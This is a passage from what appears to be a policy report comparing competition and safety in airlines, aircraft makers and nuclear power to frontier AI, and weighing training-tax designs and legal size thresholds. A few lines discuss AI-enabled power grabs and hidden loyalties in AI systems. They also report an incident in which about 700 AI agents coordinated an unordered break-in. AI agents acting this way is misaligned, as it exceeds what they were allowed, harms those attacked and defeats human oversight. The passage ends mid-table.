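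Products built on the same model share its flaws. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance a year of a flaw that shuts it down. If everyone uses one model, there is a 2 percent chance that every service fails at once. With five equally popular models and independent flaws, the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.6 percent, but the other four would almost certainly keep working. Having more models is therefore safer when the danger is a shutdown, because customers can switch, but less safe when one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster.

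In practice, different developers' flaws are not independent. Followers train on answers from leaders' models, developers copy one another's methods, and Irregular's tests exposed outside companies to models from more than one developer. Adding a developer that uses the same testing company would add little protection against that company's mistakes.

The most serious danger is that whoever controls the leading systems could use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people seizing power have so far needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do that work instead. The paper warns of systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in systems that others trust, and a small group having sole access to dangerous capabilities. The July attack, in which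 about 700 agents coordinated a break-in that nobody had ordered, is a modest example of AI doing what once took a large team of people.

A rival with a comparable system could help a government detect or resist a developer's attempt to seize power. How far the rival trails the leader matters most, because four developers that are years behind would offer little protection. More frontier developers would mean more groups capable of such an attempt, and more places from which someone could steal a system. A government could also seize power itself, and would find it easier to take over one company than five.

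This argument conflicts with some of the racing models. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead makes the leader more careful, but it would also make it harder for anyone else to stop a leader that misused its system. Careful outside monitoring could reduce this danger, though monitoring is harder when only one company fully understands the most capable systems.

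## Profits, competition and accidents in airlines and nuclear power

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to compare its accident record under many developers with its record under few. Airlines and nuclear power have decades of records, and competition in both industries changed abruptly. In 1978, Congress began to let American airlines choose their own fares and routes. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete in electricity markets.

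The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by nearly a hundred experts backed by 30 governments, cites early aviation as a case in which thin profit margins led airlines to cut corners. Its references include *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a survey of airline studies by the economist Nancy Rose, but the accidents in that survey date from 1955 onwards. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) describes aviation's first decades as an unregulated field of pioneers, and says the policy decisions that did most for safety were made between 1945 and 1965. Early airlines had thin margins, unreliable aircraft and few rules at the same time, so their crashes cannot show the effect of thin margins alone. Airlines from the 1960s onwards provide a better test.

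### Profitability and concentration

One argument is that profitability makes airlines safer, because a profitable airline can pay for newer aircraft and experienced pilots and has more to lose if a crash ruins it. Another is that concentration makes them safer, because airlines with few rivals lose fewer customers when they raise fares, and so are under less pressure to save money on maintenance.

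Firms with few rivals often earn more, so it is easy to mistake evidence about how profits affect accidents for evidence about how competition affects them. But high profits and weak competition don't always occur together. Southwest Airlines made a profit every year from 1973 to 2019 in a market with many competitors, and Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024 with only one large rival.

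A tax can also change profits without changing the number of firms. In the earlier example of five identical firms, the usage tax kept all five in the market but took almost all their profit. If thin margins make firms careless, this tax could make developers less safe even with the same number of rivals. The flat fee left fewer firms with more profit each, so someone who believes either argument should prefer it.

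### Why accident records are hard to read

Serious accidents are so rare that a decade of records can easily make the more dangerous of two airlines look safer. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American airlines, which on average each had one fatal accident every six years. If one airline has that average risk and another is twice as dangerous, then over ten years the dangerous airline has a 16 percent chance of having at most one fatal accident, while the average one has a 23 percent chance of having three or more.

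Even industry-wide accident rates fluctuate from year to year. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data*, the accident rate for large American carriers rose 58 percent in 1995, while the fatal accident rate fell 27 percent.

Researchers can also count incidents, which are dangerous events that do no serious harm. Incidents are about 30 times as common as accidents in Rose's data, but airlines report many of them voluntarily, so a careful airline may report more incidents than a careless one and look less safe.

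Low profits may also be the result of an accident rather than its cause, because a crash costs an airline money. Rose therefore compares each year's accidents with the previous year's profits. Good managers may also both raise profits and prevent accidents, which would create a link even if money had no effect on safety. Comparing an airline with itself in other years removes most of this problem, unless its management changes.

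The hardest problem in linking airline mergers to safety is that safety technology improves for every airline. The number of major American airlines fell from 26 to 12 between 2002 and 2019, according to The National Interest's *There Was Strong Competition Among U.S. Airlines Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*. The fatal accident rate was also falling, and Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) puts it at one for every 16.3 million flight hours. The mergers may not explain this decline, because airlines also got better engines, collision-warning systems and flight simulators over the same decades, and would have got them without merging.

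### Airline profits and accidents

Early studies found no link between profits and safety. Devra Golbe (1986) compared 11 major domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could well have been due to chance. Rose points out that with so few airlines and so few accidents, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Rose's own study covers 1957 to 1986. It assumes that an airline's expected number of accidents is

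departures × e^(bM + other factors),

where M is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The other factors include the average length of flights and the year. Rose estimates b at −0.97. An airline whose margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in the sample, should therefore have about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

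The standard error is 0.54, so this estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. The estimate is larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself over time. But the effect is small next to technical progress. Rose's figures imply that accident rates fell by about 7 percent a year for all airlines, so a large gain in profitability was associated with about the same reduction as one year of ordinary improvement.

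The average also hides differences by airline size. The table uses Rose's estimates, which compare each airline with itself over time, to show the predicted effect of a margin 5 points higher.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | −9% | −13% |
| Large | −3% (could be chance) | +4% |

The accident figures are too imprecise to show that size matters, but the incident figures are precise enough. The increase for large airlines may only mean that richer ones report more incidents. "Small" is relative, because the sample leaves out the commuter airlines that fly the smallest aircraft.

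Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow for safety spending, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, may watch them more closely. Either could keep their safety steady through a financially bad year. Small airlines would have more freedom to cut safety spending.

Later studies mostly support the link for small airlines. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) covered more years after deregulation and also found that airlines with lower profits had more accidents, especially the smaller regional ones. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports mixed results, including tests in which profitability had no effect on accidents.

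According to Brigham Young University, Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were much higher or much lower than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Perhaps managers who are close to a target cut spending to reach it, while managers far from it have no reason to.

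Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, avoids some of the problems of comparing airlines by studying fuel prices, which no single airline controls. Using monthly American data from 1990 to 2014, he finds that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents. Violations of workplace safety rules also rose, which suggests that managers were saving money. The fuel result is significant only at a three-month delay, so it warrants some caution.

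Low-cost airlines are not necessarily less safe, though. *Safety Performance Comparisons in Scheduled U.S. Carrier Operations*, an exploratory study, found that they had a better safety record than traditional and regional airlines from 2000 to 2004.

The claim that thin margins make airlines less safe is fairly well supported for small airlines and weakly supported for large ones. None of these results shows that having fewer airlines would make flying safer. Rose says her findings are not a case for or against deregulation, because that would also require knowing how deregulation affected profits.

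### Accidents after deregulation

Before 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board approved fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to neglect safety. The table averages the yearly figures for large scheduled airlines from the federal *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996*.

| Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
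|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | 0.42 | 0.053 |
| 1979–86 | 0.26 | 0.039 |
| 1987–90 | 0.25 | 0.049 |

Flying was getting safer before deregulation and continued to get safer afterward, so the better question is whether progress slowed. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and found that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to it, although rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. She doubts that deregulation would cause a change that appeared ten years later.

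Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn looked at what caused the accidents. If airlines had been saving on maintenance, accidents from equipment failure should have become a larger share of the total. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents per departure fell by 54 percent at the established airlines, while those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent.

Raghavan and Rhoades conclude instead that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Part of the difference may come from the FAA moving many commuter airlines into the same category as the large carriers in 1997. Their claim does not fit the figures up to 1990.

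The evidence on new airlines is mixed. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight between 1979 and 1986 was one in 11.8 million on an established airline and one in 870,000 on a new one. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, each from a single crash. Studies that count all accidents found new airlines about as safe as established ones, and one of these, by Andrew Evans, found that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents after accounting for other differences. Evans suggests that the FAA may have inspected them more thoroughly. Rose also finds that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, so new airlines may be worse at avoiding rare disasters even if they are good at avoiding minor accidents.

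Commuter airlines are an example of tighter rules improving safety. In the late 1970s, the FAA required them to have better-qualified pilots, more training and more maintenance. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents. Competition increased over the same period, and the fall was far larger than any change Rose attributes to profits.

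Only a few studies measure concentration directly. Stamolampros finds that a 1 percent increase in the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index during a month was associated with 2.9 percent fewer accidents and serious incidents, but the margin of error just includes zero. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, studied accidents from 1995 to 2018 and found that they injured fewer people when the market was less competitive. He concludes that airlines reinvest part of their extra profits in safety.

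Both results rest mainly on month-to-month changes in a national index, which may reflect seasonal travel more than mergers. A national index is also a poor measure of how many airlines compete on a given route. Sleiman's study measures how badly accidents hurt people, so it cannot show whether accidents became rarer.

Sleiman also recommends more FAA audits, partly because they would raise barriers to entry and make the market less competitive. That would be a strange reason to choose audits, since evidence from commuter airlines suggests that better enforcement improves safety whether or not it keeps competitors out.

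### What an accident costs the company

If customers and investors punished companies severely for accidents, the number of competitors might matter less for safety. Rose describes a study of 62 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985, in which the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. If each life is valued at $6 million, a crash that kills 100 people does $600 million of harm. Insurance covers much of what the airline owes the victims, so its owners lose far less than society does.

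Before deregulation, customers did not react measurably to crashes. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's passengers over the next four months, although this estimate comes from only 13 accidents. Competition may have given passengers slightly more power to punish a careless airline, because they had alternatives.

Regulators can impose much larger costs. In May 1979, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The manufacturer's shares fell by about 10 percent in four days, and by another 10 percent when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded every DC-10. Passengers did not noticeably avoid the DC-10 after it returned to service. Rose thinks investors may have been responding more to the FAA's actions than to damage to the company's reputation.

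### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Making aircraft resembles developing frontier AI more closely than running an airline does. Developing a new aircraft requires billions of dollars in sunk costs, and the manufacturer with the better product wins orders for many years. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. A market split equally between two firms has a concentration index of 5,000, far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

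In 2011, American Airlines was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neos. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. The new engines could push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the system to head-to-head rivalry and time pressure.

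MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a reason to play down differences from the old one. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

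The FAA had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act for the regulator while Boeing paid them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), 39 percent of these employees said in an internal survey that they had felt undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

Boeing earned about $10 billion in 2018 and had spent heavily on buying back its own shares, so thin margins do not explain these decisions. Having only one rival did not make it cautious either. The case fits the models in which a single competitor is enough to cause a race, although one company's behaviour cannot show which model is right.

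A third manufacturer would not necessarily have helped. Around 1970, McDonnell Douglas was rushing to sell the DC-10 before Lockheed could sell its similar TriStar, while Boeing was already selling the larger 747. In 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight, but the crew landed the plane. The FAA let the manufacturer fix the fault through a voluntary notice instead of a binding order. Two years later, another DC-10 cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines flight near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people, as many as the two 737 MAX crashes combined. In both the DC-10 and 737 MAX cases, the rivalry was intense and the regulator relied too much on the company.

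Having few manufacturers made it harder for airlines to respond. Airbus had already sold several years of production, so airlines that distrusted the 737 MAX could not quickly buy a different plane. Regulators still grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing put the cost at more than $20 billion.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Before the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities with a regional monopoly. State regulators set their prices to cover their costs plus a return, so a utility could usually charge customers for safety spending. For example, Lochbaum (2014) reports in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* that around 1990 the owner of the two Susquehanna reactors in Pennsylvania spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator. The strongest case for protecting companies from competition is that,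 like these utilities, they would have money for precautions and no rival could undercut them for spending it.

When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of all commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions by comparing the change in safety at plants that utilities sold with the change at plants they kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that unplanned shutdowns fell from 2.0 to 1.2 a year at the sold plants and from 1.8 to 1.3 at the others. The first group improved by 0.8 and the second by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the sales is 0.3 fewer shutdowns a year. Improvements that reached every plant, such as better equipment,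 cancel out.

Hausman used several measures of safety, including unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, because serious nuclear accidents are far too rare to compare. She found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. The method cannot rule out that plants sold after a bad period would have improved anyway. Small safety failures are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a meltdown.

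An independent owner has a good reason to avoid even minor incidents. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue for every day it is shut down. Under the old system, customers often paid for part of that loss.

Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that the same sales increased the electricity generated by each reactor by about 10 percent, mainly because the new owners kept shutdowns shorter. The sales also concentrated ownership. Most utilities had run one or two reactors, but three companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

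Supporters of competition and of consolidation can therefore both cite this result. The sales ended price regulation and brought in owners that ran many reactors, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. Owning more reactors gave these companies little power over electricity prices, because they still competed with coal and gas plants. But they gained experience, since a lesson from one reactor could help them run others. A government that reduced the number of AI developers to make AI safer could expect less of this benefit, because a company may learn from training more models but does not inherit the experience of a rival that leaves the market.

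### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant belonged to one company, but the whole American nuclear industry suffered, and no American company ordered a new reactor for about thirty years. Within nine months, the operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), now the industry's best-known safety institution. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other operators, who know how a well-run plant works and where to look for problems in a badly run one.

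INPO grades each plant and keeps the grades from the public, but it still puts pressure on weak plants, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Chief executives learn the grades at a yearly meeting in front of their peers, so everyone in the room knows whose plant is endangering the rest. If a chief executive does not act, INPO can go to the company's board.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the federal regulator closed the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives left in 1988.

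Insurance gives operators another reason to care about each other's plants. The operators jointly pay for damage to any member's plant through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, reported that the insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when deciding what to charge, so a bad grade costs an operator money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on compensation for nuclear accidents, each reactor's owner can also owe roughly $160 million after a serious accident at any American plant.

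This arrangement addresses a problem that Trout sees in AI. An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the developer that caused it would bear only part of the damage and so has too little reason to prevent it. Shared insurance gives the other companies a reason to watch that developer, because they would have to pay too. Airlines and manufacturers have a milder version of this shared interest. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes an Airbus advertisement that implied its aircraft were safer than Boeing's. Airlines objected strongly because doubts about one aircraft could put people off flying altogether, and Airbus withdrew the advertisement in response.

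INPO also began under unusually favourable conditions. In 1979, nearly all its members were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an engineer from one utility could see another's plant without learning anything commercially valuable. Inspectors from a rival AI developer, by contrast, would learn what the inspected company most wants to hide. INPO survived the opening of electricity markets to competition, but by then its members had worked together for almost twenty years, and they all still sold the same product, electricity.

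### Tokyo Electric and its regulator

Japan's nuclear industry also had few operators, and each had a regional monopoly on supplying households. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was the largest. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down.

In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to the commission, TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power to the plant. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but did not order it to act. In 1993, a government safety body considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power had asked the operators to supply reasons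 why this was unnecessary.

The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the operators for expertise. The commission described this as regulatory capture. Concentration probably made capture easier, because a few companies with the same interests could take a common position and no operator had a reason to expose another. Financial strain may also have mattered. An earthquake had closed TEPCO's largest plant in 2007 and pushed the company into loss, so limited competition had not guaranteed it the money for a higher sea wall.

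Japanese operators had as much reason as American ones to fear each other's accidents. After the 2011 accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, every reactor in the country had shut down by May 2012. But before the accident, no outside body with INPO's influence had pressed TEPCO to improve, and no regulator had been willing to close the plant. In autumn 2012, the government set up a more independent regulator, and the operators founded a body modelled on INPO.

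### What carries over to AI

The American airline studies all cover companies that the FAA already supervised. An airline that wanted to save money could cut only the safety spending that exceeded the legal minimum, or break the rules and hope nobody noticed. Profits and competition therefore probably had a smaller effect in Rose's data than they would have had without a regulator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can reject a drug and injured patients can sue, and that AI has few such protections. Differences in profits or competition may therefore matter more among AI developers than among airlines.

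The finding about small airlines is the most relevant to a corrective tax. A developer short of money may cut testing first, as some small airlines seem to have cut maintenance. A tax due before a new developer has any revenue could make this worse, particularly if the developer is judgment-proof and so has little to lose from an accident. But size and financial strength do not go together in AI as they did among airlines. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest developers, and both have depended on investors to cover their losses. It is unclear whether they would behave like the large airlines in Rose's study or the small ones.

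Airlines and nuclear operators also face dangers that engineers understand well. Inspectors know that metal cracks and pilots get tired, and they can look for these problems before anyone is hurt. AI evaluators have no comparable list of known dangers, and the behaviour of its own agents surprised OpenAI in July 2026. This would make peer inspection harder in AI, but also more valuable, since each developer sees failures that the others have not yet met.

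An airline doesn't win a market permanently by flying a route first. It can cancel a flight in a snowstorm and sell seats again the next day. Nuclear operators sell identical electricity and gain nothing by finishing ahead of each other. AI developers, however, may believe that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry. If so, the rush to sell the 737 MAX is a closer parallel than anything in the airline studies, and an agreement among developers would be harder to keep than INPO's rules.

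A nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, and an aircraft needs a certificate to fly. Regulators shut down Peach Bottom and grounded the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, and each time this hurt the company far more than a fall in sales would have. The European Commission can now order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. The United States has no operating licence for AI models that an agency could revoke, so OpenAI made its own decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

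## Tax designs that leave room for new firms

A training tax is due before a new developer has any revenue, so legislators may want to reduce it for new firms. They can exempt some spending, charge larger developers higher rates, tax only companies above a threshold, or give relief in a firm's first years. They can also collect the tax in full and return the money.

### Exempt amounts, rising rates and cliffs

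A tax's marginal rate, the tax on the next dollar of spending, affects how large a model a developer trains. Its average rate, the total tax divided by total spending, affects whether the developer can afford to compete. The table shows what a developer would owe under four invented taxes on its yearly training spending.

| Training spending | 25% of everything | 25% above the first $1bn | 10% from $1bn to $5bn, 40% above that | 25% of everything once spending exceeds $1bn |
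|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $250m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.1bn | $275m | $25m | $10m | $275m |
| $2bn | $500m | $250m | $100m | $500m |
| $10bn | $2,500m | $2,250m | $2,400m | $2,500m |

The largest developer owes almost the same in every column, so sparing small developers costs the government little revenue. The columns differ most for a developer growing from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. It would owe an extra $25 million with an exempt amount and an extra $275 million in the last column, a jump economists call a cliff.

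With the exempt amount, a developer that has $1.2 billion to cover both training and tax can train a model costing $1.16 billion. With the cliff, it would need more than $1.25 billion to go above the $1 billion line, so it stops there. Every developer with between $1 billion and $1.25 billion would do the same, and so would many with slightly more. Economists call this bunching, and it makes it harder for a follower to grow into a frontier developer.

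Exempt amounts and rising rates encourage companies to split up instead. A company that spends $4 billion would owe $750 million under the second schedule, but four subsidiaries spending $1 billion each would owe nothing. The usual remedy is to tax companies under common control on their combined spending. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* acknowledges the same problem in its proposal to tax larger corporate profits at higher rates. Such a tax would spare new firms, but it is meant to raise revenue and would not apply to a developer that makes no profit, however dangerous its models.

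Rising rates make sense as a corrective tax if a model that costs ten times as much is more than ten times as dangerous. If every frontier run is about equally dangerous, rising rates charge large runs too much. A cap on the total bill, which Faivre and Cen list among the design options, would hurt entrants. With a 25 percent rate and a cap of $1 billion, a developer spending $10 billion would pay 10 percent, while one spending $2 billion would pay 25 percent.

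### Relief for a firm's first years

A tax exemption for a firm's first three years would have fully covered Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs, because xAI was about two years old when it released the model. An established company might also move its next project into a new subsidiary to qualify, so eligibility would again have to depend on who controls the firm.

A government could postpone the tax instead of waiving it. In the earlier example, an entrant that paid $100 million in training tax had to recover $144 million two years later, because its investors wanted 20 percent a year. If the government let the entrant pay when the model went on sale, with 6 percent interest, the entrant would owe $112 million. The government would lose the money if the entrant failed before then. If half of all entrants did, entrants would on average pay about half the tax, although their training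 runs would be just as dangerous as anyone else's.

### Size thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws already set size thresholds, but these trigger duties such as reporting and audits rather than taxes.

| Law | Models covered | Extra condition for the heaviest duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | None based on company size | August 2025 for new models |
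| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500m | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500m | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500m | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 sets two levels of duties for AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

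The amended definitions published by the New York State Senate use the same two tests, and so does the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year. If an audit cost $10 million, it would equal 2 percent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $40 billion.

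New York's law comes closest to a tax. BillTrack50 reports that it requires large frontier developers to pay assessments to cover the cost of administering the law.

New York also changed its test before the law took effect. According to JD Supra, the version signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. That version also covered models distilled from larger ones if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. This helps new firms, but a laboratory with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, might never count as a large developer however much it spends on training.

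A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At the current rate of improvement in chips, the cost of that much computing falls by about a third each year. Unless the government raised the threshold, the tax would soon apply to companies far behind the frontier.

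Europe and California both provide for such changes. The European Commission can amend the threshold and can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, according to its *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Both matter even more for a tax, because a developer needs to know its bill before it commits the money.

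The EU rules leave extra room for companies that adapt other developers' models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. It could therefore use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model that took 10²⁶ to train without taking on those duties, although that is three times the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. According to Freshfields, if the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for models with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵. A tax that copied the one-third rule would leave start-ups free to build on open models but would also leave some very large training runs untaxed.

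### Small developers with dangerous models

An exemption for small developers assumes that they pose little risk. But the California legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed.

The cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon costs $1 billion to train today, and the tax exempts the first $500 million. After about six months, an equally dangerous model would cost less than $500 million to train, and its developer would owe nothing.

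A low threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also burden fast followers that compete on price without adding much danger. A tax can separate the two groups only if the government tests what the models can do. Developers would then have a reason to hide their models' abilities, or to avoid looking for them, so the government would need to run the tests itself or choose who does.

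### Thresholds based on company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of individual models. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

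Their main argument is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was probably trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it responds, which training thresholds don't count.

Even the total computing used to train a model is hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether it includes the computing used to create artificial training data, to restart a failed run, or to test a method that did not work. Companies could exploit any ambiguity to stay just below the threshold. A threshold based on total spending avoids most of these questions. It also covers a company that trains many small models and runs them together.

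Companies could still divide their research among separate firms to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is persuasive for subsidiaries but less so for partners where neither controls the other, such as a developer and a cloud company that owns a quarter of its shares.

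The proposal concerns regulation. A tax on all research spending would also make safety research more expensive. A government could use company spending to decide who pays and training compute to decide how much, but it would then still have to define training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could miss dangerous developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. If only a few companies behind the frontier were dangerous, a separate rule could cover them. If many were, Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus more on protecting critical infrastructure against misuse, because strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

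### Sweden's refunded charge

Sweden has shown that a tax can be high without taking much money out of an industry. Since 1992, large combustion plants there have paid a charge on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and acid rain. The charge started at 40 kronor per kilogram and rose to 50 in 2008. The government keeps less than 1 percent of the revenue for administration and returns the rest to the plants in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

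Measuring emissions continuously was too expensive for small boilers, so Sweden at first charged only plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year. Without the refund, these plants would have paid a heavy tax that their smaller competitors escaped. Sweden later lowered the threshold to 25 gigawatt-hours.

Suppose the average plant emits 0.25 kilograms per megawatt-hour. At a charge of 40 kronor per kilogram, every plant gets back 10 kronor per megawatt-hour. A plant that emits 0.15 kilograms pays 6 kronor and gains a net 4, while one that emits 0.40 pays 16 and loses a net 6. Each plant still saves nearly 40 kronor for every kilogram it avoids, since its own emissions barely affect the average.

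The OECD's *Taxation, Innovation and the Environment* (2010) reports that the share of plants with equipment to reduce these emissions rose from 7 percent to 62 percent within a year. Emissions per unit of energy fell by about 40 percent in the first decade, but total emissions fell much less because the plants produced more energy. Many plants also had emission limits in their permits, so the charge was not the only cause.

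The industry as a whole paid almost nothing. Plants with low emissions per unit of output gained at the expense of the others, and power and heating plants generally did better than pulp and paper mills. A new plant with modern equipment could gain from its first year, because its refund depended on current output instead of past emissions.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply similar reasoning to computing power. Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits the total and gives companies allowances that they can sell. A new company gets none if the government bases allowances on past use, but if it bases them on current output and an efficiency benchmark, an efficient new company gets more than it needs and can sell the rest. They argue that this would help smaller companies and academics. But their system targets energy use and access to computing, not safety.

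### Returning a training tax in equal shares

The figures that follow are the report's own arithmetic. They extend the simplified version of Sutton's theory, in which four firms share a $160 billion market and each spends $10 billion on training. Suppose the government taxes training spending at rate s and divides the revenue equally among the firms, and that each firm treats its share as a fixed sum. The refund equals the tax that the average firm pays, so firms enter until their earnings just cover training alone, as they did without a tax:

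F = M/N².

But an extra dollar of training still costs a firm 1 + s dollars, so firms stop raising their budgets where

g(1 + s)F = 2M(N − 1)²/N³.

Putting the two conditions together gives the tax rate at which N firms break even:

s = 2(N − 1)²/(gN) − 1.

With g at 4.5, the tax rate is zero for four firms, about 42 percent for five, and about 85 percent for six. At 42 percent, each of the five firms spends $6.4 billion on training and pays $2.7 billion in tax, which it then gets back.

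| | No tax | 25%, kept by the government | 25%, returned equally | 42%, returned equally | 25%, returned by sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
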